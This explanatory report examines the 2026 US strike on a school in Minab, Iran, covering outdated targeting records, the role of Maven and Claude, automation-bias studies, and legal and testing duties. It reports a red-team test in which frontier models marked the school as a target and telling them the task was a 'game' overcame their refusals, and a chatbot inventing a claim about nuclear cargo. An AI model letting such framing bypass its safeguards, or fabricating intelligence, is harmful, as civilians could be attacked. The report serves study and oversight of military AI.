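How serious this was depends partly on how many targets had such a warning, and that number isn't public. If 20 out of 1,000 had one, staff could have checked them all in an afternoon. If 900 had one, the warnings would hardly have helped staff decide which targets to check first, though they could still have started with old records of buildings in towns.

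Staff could have caught the error in several other ways. Intelligence officers are supposed to compare older DIA records with current satellite images. Reviewers look at targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if something looks odd, they can ask for software to compare images from different dates. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this. An optional procedure called target vetting checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it.

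The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent harm to civilians. Torpey reports that fewer than 20 remained across the department, a fall of roughly 90%, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to lead Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

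Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the first day, with more than 1,000 targets hit, left less time to confirm them. That pace can help explain why nobody caught the error in the last few days, but it doesn't explain the error itself, because the record had been wrong for about ten years before the war.

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. One of CNN's sources said officials understood the cause within days: "It was obviously old info." The evidence seems to have been easy to find once somebody looked, but after the strike officials had one building to examine instead of more than a thousand.

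### The dispute over AI's part

In March, officials mostly blamed people for the error. They told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other software were at fault, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A week later, Albergotti's sources also blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

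An air strike in 1999, before Maven existed, supports part of that argument by showing that this kind of error doesn't require AI. During the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. According to The New York Times, George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because staff were spread thin.

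In Bloomberg's investigation of 18 September, according to Torpey, officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and overreliance on Maven. Staff had entered the site into Maven along with other candidate targets. It was still labelled as an IRGC facility, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it isn't clear why.

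On this account, Maven contributed to the strike without generating any false information; the false information was already in the database. In another case that Torpey mentions, a chatbot gave an American special operations analyst a made-up claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The danger at Minab was that people who believed the software was checking the records would have less reason to check them themselves.

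The reports by CNN and Bloomberg are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources said officials bypassed warnings, while Bloomberg's said users were waiting for warnings that never came. The sources may have been talking about different software, or planners may have dismissed the warnings in one system and passed the target to people who then saw no warning in Maven.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Software can therefore do at least some of the checking that users had expected, but this doesn't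 show that Palantir had promised such checking before the strike.

Claude's role is even less clear. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets, and The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't create targets directly and instead works with Maven to identify points of interest. None of these accounts establishes that Claude helped choose the school as a target.

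Most of the disagreement between March and September is about what counts as a cause. People created and kept the false label, and without it Maven would have had no basis for recommending a school. The label would still have been in the database if staff had not used Maven, and American forces might well have hit the school anyway. Maven may have changed how many targets staff could approve in a day and how much they trusted the records. Slower work would have prevented the strike only if staff had used the extra time to check the building, and there is reason to doubt that they would have, because earlier reviews had missed the change.

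The full Pentagon report might settle some of this. The United States had opened a formal investigation by 11 March (OPB, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it (CNN, carried by Egypt Independent). On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). On 13 July Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

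According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would not release the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. None of the sources consulted mentions a release since then.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime (Le Poidevin, 2026, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). According to Torpey, the mission concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) disputes the mission's legal reasoning, and *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues that the mission could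 have made a more convincing case.

### Whether current models recognise the school

In November 2026, researchers tested whether AI models would mark the same school as a target. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three exercises, two with drone images and one with real satellite images of Minab. In the Minab exercise, the company asked models to mark and prioritise targets in an area that includes the school and the military complex. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) dates the images to 2024 and 2025, so they were recent and predated the strike. Vals tested 14 models from eight developers in all, and repeated the task after telling the models that it was a game.

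EconoTimes gives results for four of the models:

| Model | Marked the school, no game | Marked the school, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0% | 34% |

Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials without the game and 23 of 32 with it, a difference too small to show that the game had an effect. With so few trials, the true rate without the game could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 80%. Because every trial concerned the same place, the results may not hold for other schools.

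The result for Opus weakens Albergotti's argument that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake. The wall and playground had been there for years when the satellites took these pictures, yet the model marked the school in most trials. The argument may hold for an internet search, which is a different kind of check.

OpenAI's models did better when the task wasn't described as a game, but they may not have recognised the school. Calling the task a game led them to mark the school in roughly a third of trials, even though the picture was the same. Without that description, they may have been refusing the task or holding back. Vals found that refusals were uncommon across its tests and that describing the task as a game nearly always overcame them.

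A fuller test of recognition would compare how often each model marked the school with how often it marked the military buildings next door. If a model marked both 70% of the time, it wasn't distinguishing between them. Marking the military buildings 99% of the time and the school 70% of the time would show some ability to distinguish them, but far too little to protect the school.

Vals didn't evaluate targeting accuracy in general, performance in real American military workflows or compliance with the law, and it didn't ask the models to decide on strikes. Central Command had other data and software in February, so the test isn't evidence of what went wrong there. But the test is a good reason not to make a current model with a recent picture the only check on an old record.

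EconoTimes reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch the tested examples violated its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on changes to its models that cover drones and drone software. Measures like these mainly affect whether a model will help with targeting at all. If an armed force is permitted to use a model for targeting, the model must still be able to recognise a school.

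### Checking old records against public sources

The military's own database was wrong about the Minab site, although public sources correctly showed a school there. The school had a website, was active on social media and appeared on Google Maps. Reuters also found it in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. Some targeting experts therefore want software to check every target against services such as Google Maps and refer any discrepancy to a person, The Decoder reports.

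Such a check could be quick. Suppose software searches for schools, clinics and places of worship within 100 metres of each of 1,000 targets and finds one near 150 of them. If an analyst needs ten minutes to review each of those 150, the work takes 25 hours, or five hours for a team of five. The search would have flagged the Minab school even if its pin on the map had been on the wrong side of the wall. It could still miss a school that nobody had put on the map, so finding nothing wouldn't prove that a building was military.

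Public listings go out of date too. A school's website can stay online for years after the school closes, so the Minab school's website alone would have been weak evidence that children were in the building in February 2026. A recent post about lessons or a new satellite image of the playground in use would have been much stronger evidence. An undated listing, like an unverified post, can still be enough reason to delay an attack, but not to launch one.

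## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Reviewers looked at the Minab building several times, but the school stayed on the target list. Requiring a person to review every target therefore offers little protection by itself. Its value depends on what the reviewer sees, how long they have to act, and whether the attack goes ahead if they do nothing.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

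| Form of control | What the person sees | Time to act | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | A particular target, on live video or in a target record | As long as the target stays and the weapon can wait | No attack |
| Supervising with the power to stop | The target the weapon has selected, if the link works | From the selection until shortly before impact | The attack goes ahead |
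| Setting limits before launch | Maps, reports and a description of the target, but not the object itself | Until launch | The weapon attacks if it finds a match |

According to Bode and Watts, makers of loitering munitions usually advertise a form of approval in which the operator authorises an attack on a target the system has selected, watches through a two-way datalink and can call off the dive. If the munition can circle for half an hour, the operator has time to ask headquarters a question, but this helps only if someone there knows the answer.

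A supervisor has much less time. Suppose again that a drone recognises its target 33 seconds before impact. If the supervisor needs five seconds to notice, and the stop command must arrive three seconds before impact, 25 seconds remain for the decision. Someone supervising five drones that attack at once has five seconds for each. Jamming the communication link can also block the stop command.

Two accidents with the American Patriot air defence system killed three people in 2003. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to faults in automatic tracking and identification, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. The crews could intervene, but this was of little use when they normally left the decision to the machine.

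People who set limits before launch may have days to decide, but they never see the object that the weapon attacks. Their judgment can also become outdated while the weapon searches, which is one of the legal concerns Blanchard and Bruun raise. Suppose planners establish at noon that a road carries only military traffic, and they allow the weapon to attack there until four. If a bus full of villagers turns onto the road at two, the weapon could attack it while staying within limits that were sensible when the planners set them.

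### Direct and indirect risk

The risk from decision support software is indirect, because a person has to act on a wrong output before it does harm. Blanchard and Bruun contrast this with the direct risk from an autonomous weapon, which will attack a civilian if it mistakes them for a fighter and nothing prevents the attack.

The indirect route, in which software recommends targets and people approve them, is safer than an autonomous weapon only if people sometimes refuse. If 5 of 100 recommended targets are wrong, a reviewer who rejects four of those five allows one wrong attack, while a reviewer who approves everything allows five, as many as an autonomous weapon with the same error rate. Blanchard and Bruun call software a de facto autonomous weapon when people approve everything it recommends. They think Israel's Gospel system, which recommends targets in Gaza, could become one because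 the system reportedly favours rapid approval, even though people formally authorise the strikes.

Reviewers also can't take into account information the software never shows them. Decision support software filters information so that people can cope with the volume, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that such design choices can cause harm even when nothing malfunctions. If the filter drops a resident's post about families in the basement of a targeted building, the reviewer may approve the strike without knowing they are there.

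Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is people's over-reliance on it, not autonomy itself. That describes decision support well. But when a weapon chooses its own target after launch, people can over-rely on it only before launch, when they decide to trust it to operate in an area, because no one reviews its choice of target afterward.

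### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may follow wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. Users reportedly expected Maven to flag old records, so they may have made the second mistake before the Minab strike.

The most direct military evidence comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?* In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After answering, they usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries,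 aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. A statistical model of only the trials with wrong advice puts the rates at about 8% and 18%, so the cadets resisted bad advice much better. Training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The study also couldn't measure how often people miss a problem because no alarm alerts them to it.

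Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of machines. That figure looks inflated because the 516 trials they count seem to include some in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which would give about 519 trials with advice in total.

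The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults. In that survey, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Some of the advice was right, so these figures measure willingness to follow an AI, not mistakes. Still, they give some reason to worry about staff who have had only a short introduction to AI.

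People followed AI far more readily in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The participants, 135 in one experiment and 423 in the other, played drone operators. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols, and then had to recall the symbol on one of them. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they didn't know that its advice was random.

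When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the robot's advice was random and gave no evidence that they were right. A copied post can likewise make an analyst more confident without adding evidence.

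Participants had some reason to change their minds, because they were unsure of their memories and never learned who had been right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures, so the percentages don't predict how often targeting staff would give in.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) found that labels imitating AI had no statistically significant effect on whether trainee officers in Australia decided to shoot an approaching person. Each participant watched 12 videos, which were clear for 54 participants and blurred for the other 27. The videos carried correct labels, incorrect labels or none.

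However, the samples were too small to rule out an effect. In one blurred scenario, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant. The Australians could also see the person, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. A reviewer who has to judge from a score whether soldiers sleep in a building is probably closer to Holbrook's participants, because the reviewer can't see the answer directly.

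In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of a military ethics exercise, participants questioned a robot adviser's moral judgment and none reported following it blindly. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than a count of reversed decisions, because people may not notice when they defer to a machine.

### The reported 20-second reviews

The best-known account of hasty review concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the army had used it to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 and was reportedly right about 90% of the time (Fortune, 2024). One source, quoted in Longreads (2024), said reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just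 to make sure it was a man. Officers reportedly did not have to examine the raw intelligence.

If that account is right, confirming that a target was a man could have caught few of the errors. At 90% accuracy, 100 of every 1,000 people marked would be the wrong people, and the check would remove only the women among them. If five of those 100 were women, 95 errors would remain, however sceptical the reviewer was about AI.

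A shortage of time may not explain such short reviews. Common Dreams quotes one of the officers as saying he handled dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 reviews would take only 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift, which would allow eight minutes for each. The officers may have had other work, but it seems from these figures that somebody had decided 20 seconds was enough.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue all contributed to quick approvals. But if commanders told officers that they needn't look at the evidence, officers who approved targets quickly were following instructions more than showing bias. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction more generally, noting that an army can order its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants.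 Training individual reviewers to be sceptical would do little to counter such an order.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects the account. It told The Washington Times (2024) that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that analysts must independently verify targets. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that the IDF calls Lavender a database, not a list of confirmed targets. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF said it attacks only military targets and operatives and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions.

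In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues also call the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post article, they say Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike, but they don't set out the evidence. A low confidence threshold would also be compatible with short reviews, since a reviewer who needs less certainty can stop sooner.

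Much of the dispute is between what officers say they did and what the army says its rules required. Both accounts could be accurate, because analysts may not have followed the rule requiring them to verify targets. Logs of how long each target stayed open on a reviewer's screen could settle part of the dispute, but none of the sources consulted includes such logs. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that finding is right, longer reviews would have helped only where officers looked beyond the data on the screen.

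### What a score and a picture leave out

Lavender reportedly worked from surveillance data, but a reviewer of fused open sources faces the same difficulty. Take the printing works, where copies of one synthetic picture raised the estimate of military use to 94%. Suppose the reviewer sees that score and a satellite image of six vans. The image confirms that the building exists and perhaps that no crowd is standing outside. The screen would look the same in each of these cases:

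| Problem with the evidence | Information that could expose it |
|---|---|
| Three posts are copies of one | The original source of each report |
| An enemy planted the post | The account's history, and whether anyone else saw the soldiers |
| Soldiers were there but left last month | The date when somebody last saw them |
| Residents say the building is still a printing works | The evidence against military use |

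If reviewers have only a screen with an undated score, neither more time nor more reviewers would help. Four people who see the same score will probably all miss that it relies on an old report, just as several sources can share one error, so four signatures provide little more protection than one.

A better display would show 50% next to the 94%, in case the reports are copies. It would also show the one original post with its date and F6 grade, and group the copies underneath. Next to these it would list the evidence against, such as a current business listing for the printing works and any source that had observed the building without seeing soldiers. The reviewer could then see that the strike depends on one picture posted by a stranger.

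None of the experiments described above tested such a display. The argument for it is that reviewers can't detect a copied or old report without this information, but they may still ignore it. Officials at Minab reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence was old.

Evidence on related measures is mixed. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the output and verify it independently. But explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A tired reviewer might take a long list of sources as a sign of quality without opening any of them.

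Information about reliability can influence people. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description, though, had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. A label calling a source reliable is equally useless if nobody has checked the source's record.

Another proposal is to make people think before they see the machine's advice, or to give advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues suggest both, citing a meal-planning study in which measures to encourage analytical thinking reduced overtrust. But deciding first isn't enough, since their own participants did so in every trial and still reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed. The participants had no way to check who was right, so access to the underlying reports matters as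 much as the order of the steps.

### When the machine is right or time is short

People also make mistakes by ignoring machines that are right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In one clear scenario in the Australian experiment, replacing a rifle with an oddly shaped camera reduced the estimated chance of a correct decision from 94% to 32%. Correct labels made no significant difference, even though an accurate label should have helped there.

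Trusting the robot did so much harm in Holbrook's experiments because its advice was random. The same trust would have been useful with a good adviser. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, its errors had been independent of the participants' errors, and people had been just as ready to switch, accuracy in the first experiment would have risen from 72% to over 80%.

Better software can reduce the total number of errors but make reviewers less careful, which leaves an army more vulnerable if an enemy finds a new way to deceive the software. According to Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, people show more automation bias when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose software gets 100 of 1,000 targets wrong and reviewers catch half, leaving 50 errors. If improved software gets only ten wrong and complacent reviewers catch two, eight remain. But if a new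 deception causes the software to get 100 wrong again, the same reviewers, still catching one in five, miss 80.

Slow review can also lead to deaths. Suppose ten more minutes of checking an apparent rocket launcher would cut the chance of a wrong strike from 10% to 4%, and a wrong strike kills five civilians on average. The delay would save an average of 0.3 lives. But suppose also that there is a 90% chance the launcher is real, and a 20% chance that a real one fires within those ten minutes and kills two people. The delay would then lead to an average of 0.36 deaths, so on these invented figures the army should strike sooner.

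Staff can often do the slow part of a review before time runs short. Blanchard and Bruun describe another Israeli system, "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a person already chosen as a target is at a given place. Operators need to check quickly whether he is there now, but analysts could have spent an hour days earlier checking whether he was a fighter.

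## Testing, legal duties and international rules

Staff need to check recognition software's flags more carefully if those flags are often wrong. They usually can't work out how often flags will be wrong from the manufacturer's published accuracy figure, because that also depends on where they use the software.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

In a hypothetical district with 10,000 vehicles, 100 are military. A detector finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. This gives 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the flags are right.

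The detector is still 95% accurate overall, because it correctly ignores 9,405 civilian vehicles. A useless program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Now suppose staff use the same detector in an area where troops are gathering and half of the 10,000 vehicles are military:

| | District | Gathering area |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 5,000 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 4,500 |
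| False flags | 495 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 92.5% |

The flags are far more trustworthy in the second area, even though overall accuracy is slightly lower there. Ukraine gives a figure of 70% for Avengers, and Bloomberg reported 60% for Maven, but neither figure comes with a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't do this calculation for either system.

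For 90% of the flags in the district to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles, a rate of 0.1% instead of 5%. Showing that the rate is this low takes a large test. Even if a detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 civilian vehicles, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its true error rate on such vehicles is below about 0.1%. They also need 3,000 different vehicles in realistic surroundings, because 3,000 frames of the same ten vans would show little about how the detector handles other vehicles.

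An average error rate can also hide which civilians are at risk. Suppose the district has 9,000 civilian cars and 900 civilian buses and trucks. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the cars and 45% of the buses and trucks has an average error rate of 5%, but it would be far more dangerous to use at a bus station than in a car park.

### How changing feeds undermine a test

A test before fielding measures how a system performs with the data available at the time, but public feeds can change within weeks. When Planet Labs lengthened its delay on images of the Middle East from four days to two weeks, any software that relied on them had to work with older pictures, even though its code had not changed.

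The share of fakes can change just as quickly. Suppose software accepts 80% of genuine posts about soldiers in a building and 50% of fake ones. In a test with 950 genuine posts and 50 fakes, it accepts 760 genuine posts and 25 fakes, so about 3% of the accepted posts are fake. If an enemy campaign later raises the number of fakes to 400 in every 1,000 posts, the software recognises fakes as well as it did in the test, but it now accepts 480 genuine posts and 200 fakes, so about 29% of the accepted posts are fake.

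In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) list sensitivity to changing data among the ways AI differs from ordinary software. They argue that armed forces need to keep monitoring a model and revalidate it as conditions change, rather than rely only on a good score on a fixed test.

An army could, for example, run a fresh test every month. If the system wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles, a sample of 400 known civilian vehicles should produce about 20 false flags. Chance alone would rarely push that above 29, so 35 in a month would be a clear warning. Cases with known answers are hard to find, however. After an attack, staff learn most about the places they hit, and they may record a strike on the wrong building as a success. They can check the facts more reliably in territory they control, but buildings and vehicles there may differ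 from those behind enemy lines.

To test how the system copes with deliberate deception, which repeated tests with ordinary data won't show, a separate team can plant copied posts, pictures of decoys and outdated records in a practice system, then count how many end up on the practice target list. This tests the reviewers as well as the software. If the team plants 50 records of buildings that have since become civilian, and the reviewers and software catch 35, the list still contains 15 errors, however good the image recognition is. Such tests cover only the tricks that the team thinks of, and staff who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual.

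Logs of sources help once somebody has discovered an error. If an account turns out to be fake, staff can use the log to find and suspend every pending attack that relied on it, rather than recheck the whole target list. The log should also keep contrary evidence, like the 2019 note about changes at the Minab school, so that reviewers can find it. Lugo and Davis describe a similar record for models, an "AI Bill of Materials" that lists each model's datasets and training settings. It would help developers find models trained on a poisoned dataset.

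### What the Pentagon's buying rules cover

Nobody is likely to run a test of this kind unless someone requires and funds it. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules for delivering software quickly and in small steps. The pathway's core instruction dates from October 2020. The Pentagon's budget for AI and autonomy was $13.4 billion in the 2026 financial year.

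Lugo and Davis checked whether these rules give enough guidance for AI. They followed two hypothetical purchases, one of an AI system and one of conventional software, through the planning phase. At each step, they asked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for what the buyers needed to do.

The rules worked well for general cybersecurity and for building software in modules, but they offered little or no direction on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain them, or dealing with declining performance. Lugo and Davis found guidance on human oversight scattered across supplementary documents instead of built into the plans and decisions that buyers work through. Each office therefore has to interpret the guidance for itself.

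The study examined documents and a hypothetical purchase, so it doesn't show that any real program skipped a test. A good office could write strict requirements anyway, but an office in a hurry could follow the core instruction and still have no plan for handling changes to a feed. Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway and improving its standard documents, which seems more realistic than asking every office to assemble the rules itself.

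### What the law requires before an attack

The law of war doesn't set a permitted error rate. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement on the Minab strike, sets out the main duties of an attacking force under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty:

- It must aim each attack at a specific military objective, not at civilians or civilian buildings.
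- It must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- It must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.
- It must not attack even a military objective if the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate to the expected military gain.

The detector example shows why an accuracy figure can't establish whether staff have verified a target. A flagged vehicle has a 95% chance of being military in the gathering area but only about a 15% chance in the district, which no commander could reasonably treat as verification. Military lawyers therefore need to know what share of flags is correct where the army will use the detector, and a manufacturer can't provide that figure in advance.

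Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, if it is unclear whether a school or a house is being used for military purposes, attackers must presume that it isn't. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

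Such a presumption offers little protection against a false record. At Minab, a database entry available to planners labelled the school building as military. Anyone who trusted the entry would have had no doubt about the building's status. The presumption helps only if staff treat an old, unchecked record as a reason for doubt.

### What is feasible when contrary evidence is public

Many states define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time. A crew watching a launcher prepare to fire may have only seconds to check it. But the Minab building had been in the same place for years, and the strike was part of a planned campaign. A small team could probably have compared 1,000 such targets with public maps and reviewed the discrepancies in a day. As these searches become easier, it gets harder to argue that checking a fixed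 building wasn't feasible.

Sarah Yager, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, said in March that the United States "clearly" had not taken all feasible precautions. The group relied on press reports of the preliminary military investigation, which had found that officers used outdated data. Using outdated data doesn't by itself prove a breach, because an army can take every feasible precaution and still be wrong. But the evidence that the school was on Google Maps and the later reports that officials bypassed alerts about old intelligence make the argument much stronger.

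Planners have a duty to verify the target, and a public map label that contradicts the military record is an obvious reason to look at a recent satellite image, even though an enemy might label a barracks as a school. This argument does not depend on hindsight, because a routine comparison of every target with public maps would have flagged the school.

The duty to cancel an attack raises the question of whose knowledge triggers it. The analyst's 2019 note about Minab never reached the people who planned the strike. If only the final decision-maker's knowledge counted, an army could reduce its legal risk by leaving its databases unconnected. Human Rights Watch wants investigators to consider both what those responsible knew and what they should have known, which avoids rewarding an army for keeping them uninformed.

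Individual criminal guilt requires more than a breach by the state. According to Human Rights Watch, a serious violation is a war crime if the person responsible acted deliberately or recklessly. Somebody who dismissed a warning to save time would be closer to recklessness than somebody who never saw one. The state owes full reparation for a violation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In *When Intelligence Fails*, an analysis for the legal website Just Security, Orenstein (2026) emphasises that the law is also meant to make armed forces learn from the strike and reform to prevent the next failure.

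### Legal reviews of new weapons

Additional Protocol I also requires each state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. States carry out these legal reviews during procurement, when they also specify how people will interact with the weapon, according to the notice for a March 2026 SIPRI event listed by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office.

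The phrase "some or all circumstances" matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. Suppose a munition uses the detector described above and attacks the first vehicle it flags. In the gathering area, it would usually hit a military vehicle. In the district, about 85% of the vehicles it flagged would be civilian, so using it there would be indefensible. Reviewers who approve the munition therefore need to specify where commanders may use it and the maximum number of civilian vehicles allowed in the area.

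The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, would have added some useful detail by calling on states to test weapons in realistic simulations of the places where they would operate, and to review later modifications that significantly affected how a weapon identified, selected or engaged targets. It also called for preventing systems from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning.

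Such a review could still miss a change in an open-source feed, because fake posts can come to determine where staff send a munition without changing the sensors and software that the reviewers approved. It is also less clear that states must review decision support software. The protocol covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and software that only recommends a target is not obviously any of these, though a state could choose to review it.

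### Directive 3000.09 and the dispute with Anthropic

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It doesn't ban these weapons, but it requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define which levels are appropriate, so a commander could exercise judgment by choosing an area and a time limit, without seeing each target.

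The directive also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, generally don't need this review. Because the review concerns the weapon's autonomy, a munition that flies to a building on a target list can avoid it even if people mistakenly chose the building because of a fake post.

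In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit every lawful military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to run weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

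Pentagon officials said they didn't want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but they also said a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in March Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

If the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, the limit would have restricted it little at the time. Its stronger argument is that an elected government should decide, because it answers for military decisions and a private company doesn't. But the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, while it would need the company's agreement to change a limit in a contract. Anthropic's argument about reliability can be tested, and it would be much weaker if a future model made very few errors in realistic tests and resisted deception.

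The limit on autonomous weapons would not have prevented an error like the one at Minab, because people approved that target and chose the coordinates the missile flew to. A model can help rank 1,000 targets from faulty records without controlling a weapon.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing international rules, but they didn't commit to a binding treaty.

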